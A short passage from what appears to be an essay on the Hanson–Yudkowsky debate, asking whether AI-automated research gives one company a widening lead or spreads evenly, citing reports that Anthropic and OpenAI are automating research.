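Even a perfect index at one company could not settle the dispute over locality. Hanson claims that feedback helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the leader, and testing that requires comparing companies. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that several companies are pursuing self-improving AI and that OpenAI had also reported on its progress in automating research. If they all automate at about the same pace, the feedback is shared, as Hanson expected. It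 would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky if one company kept automating a larger share of its research and kept extending its lead over its rivals.
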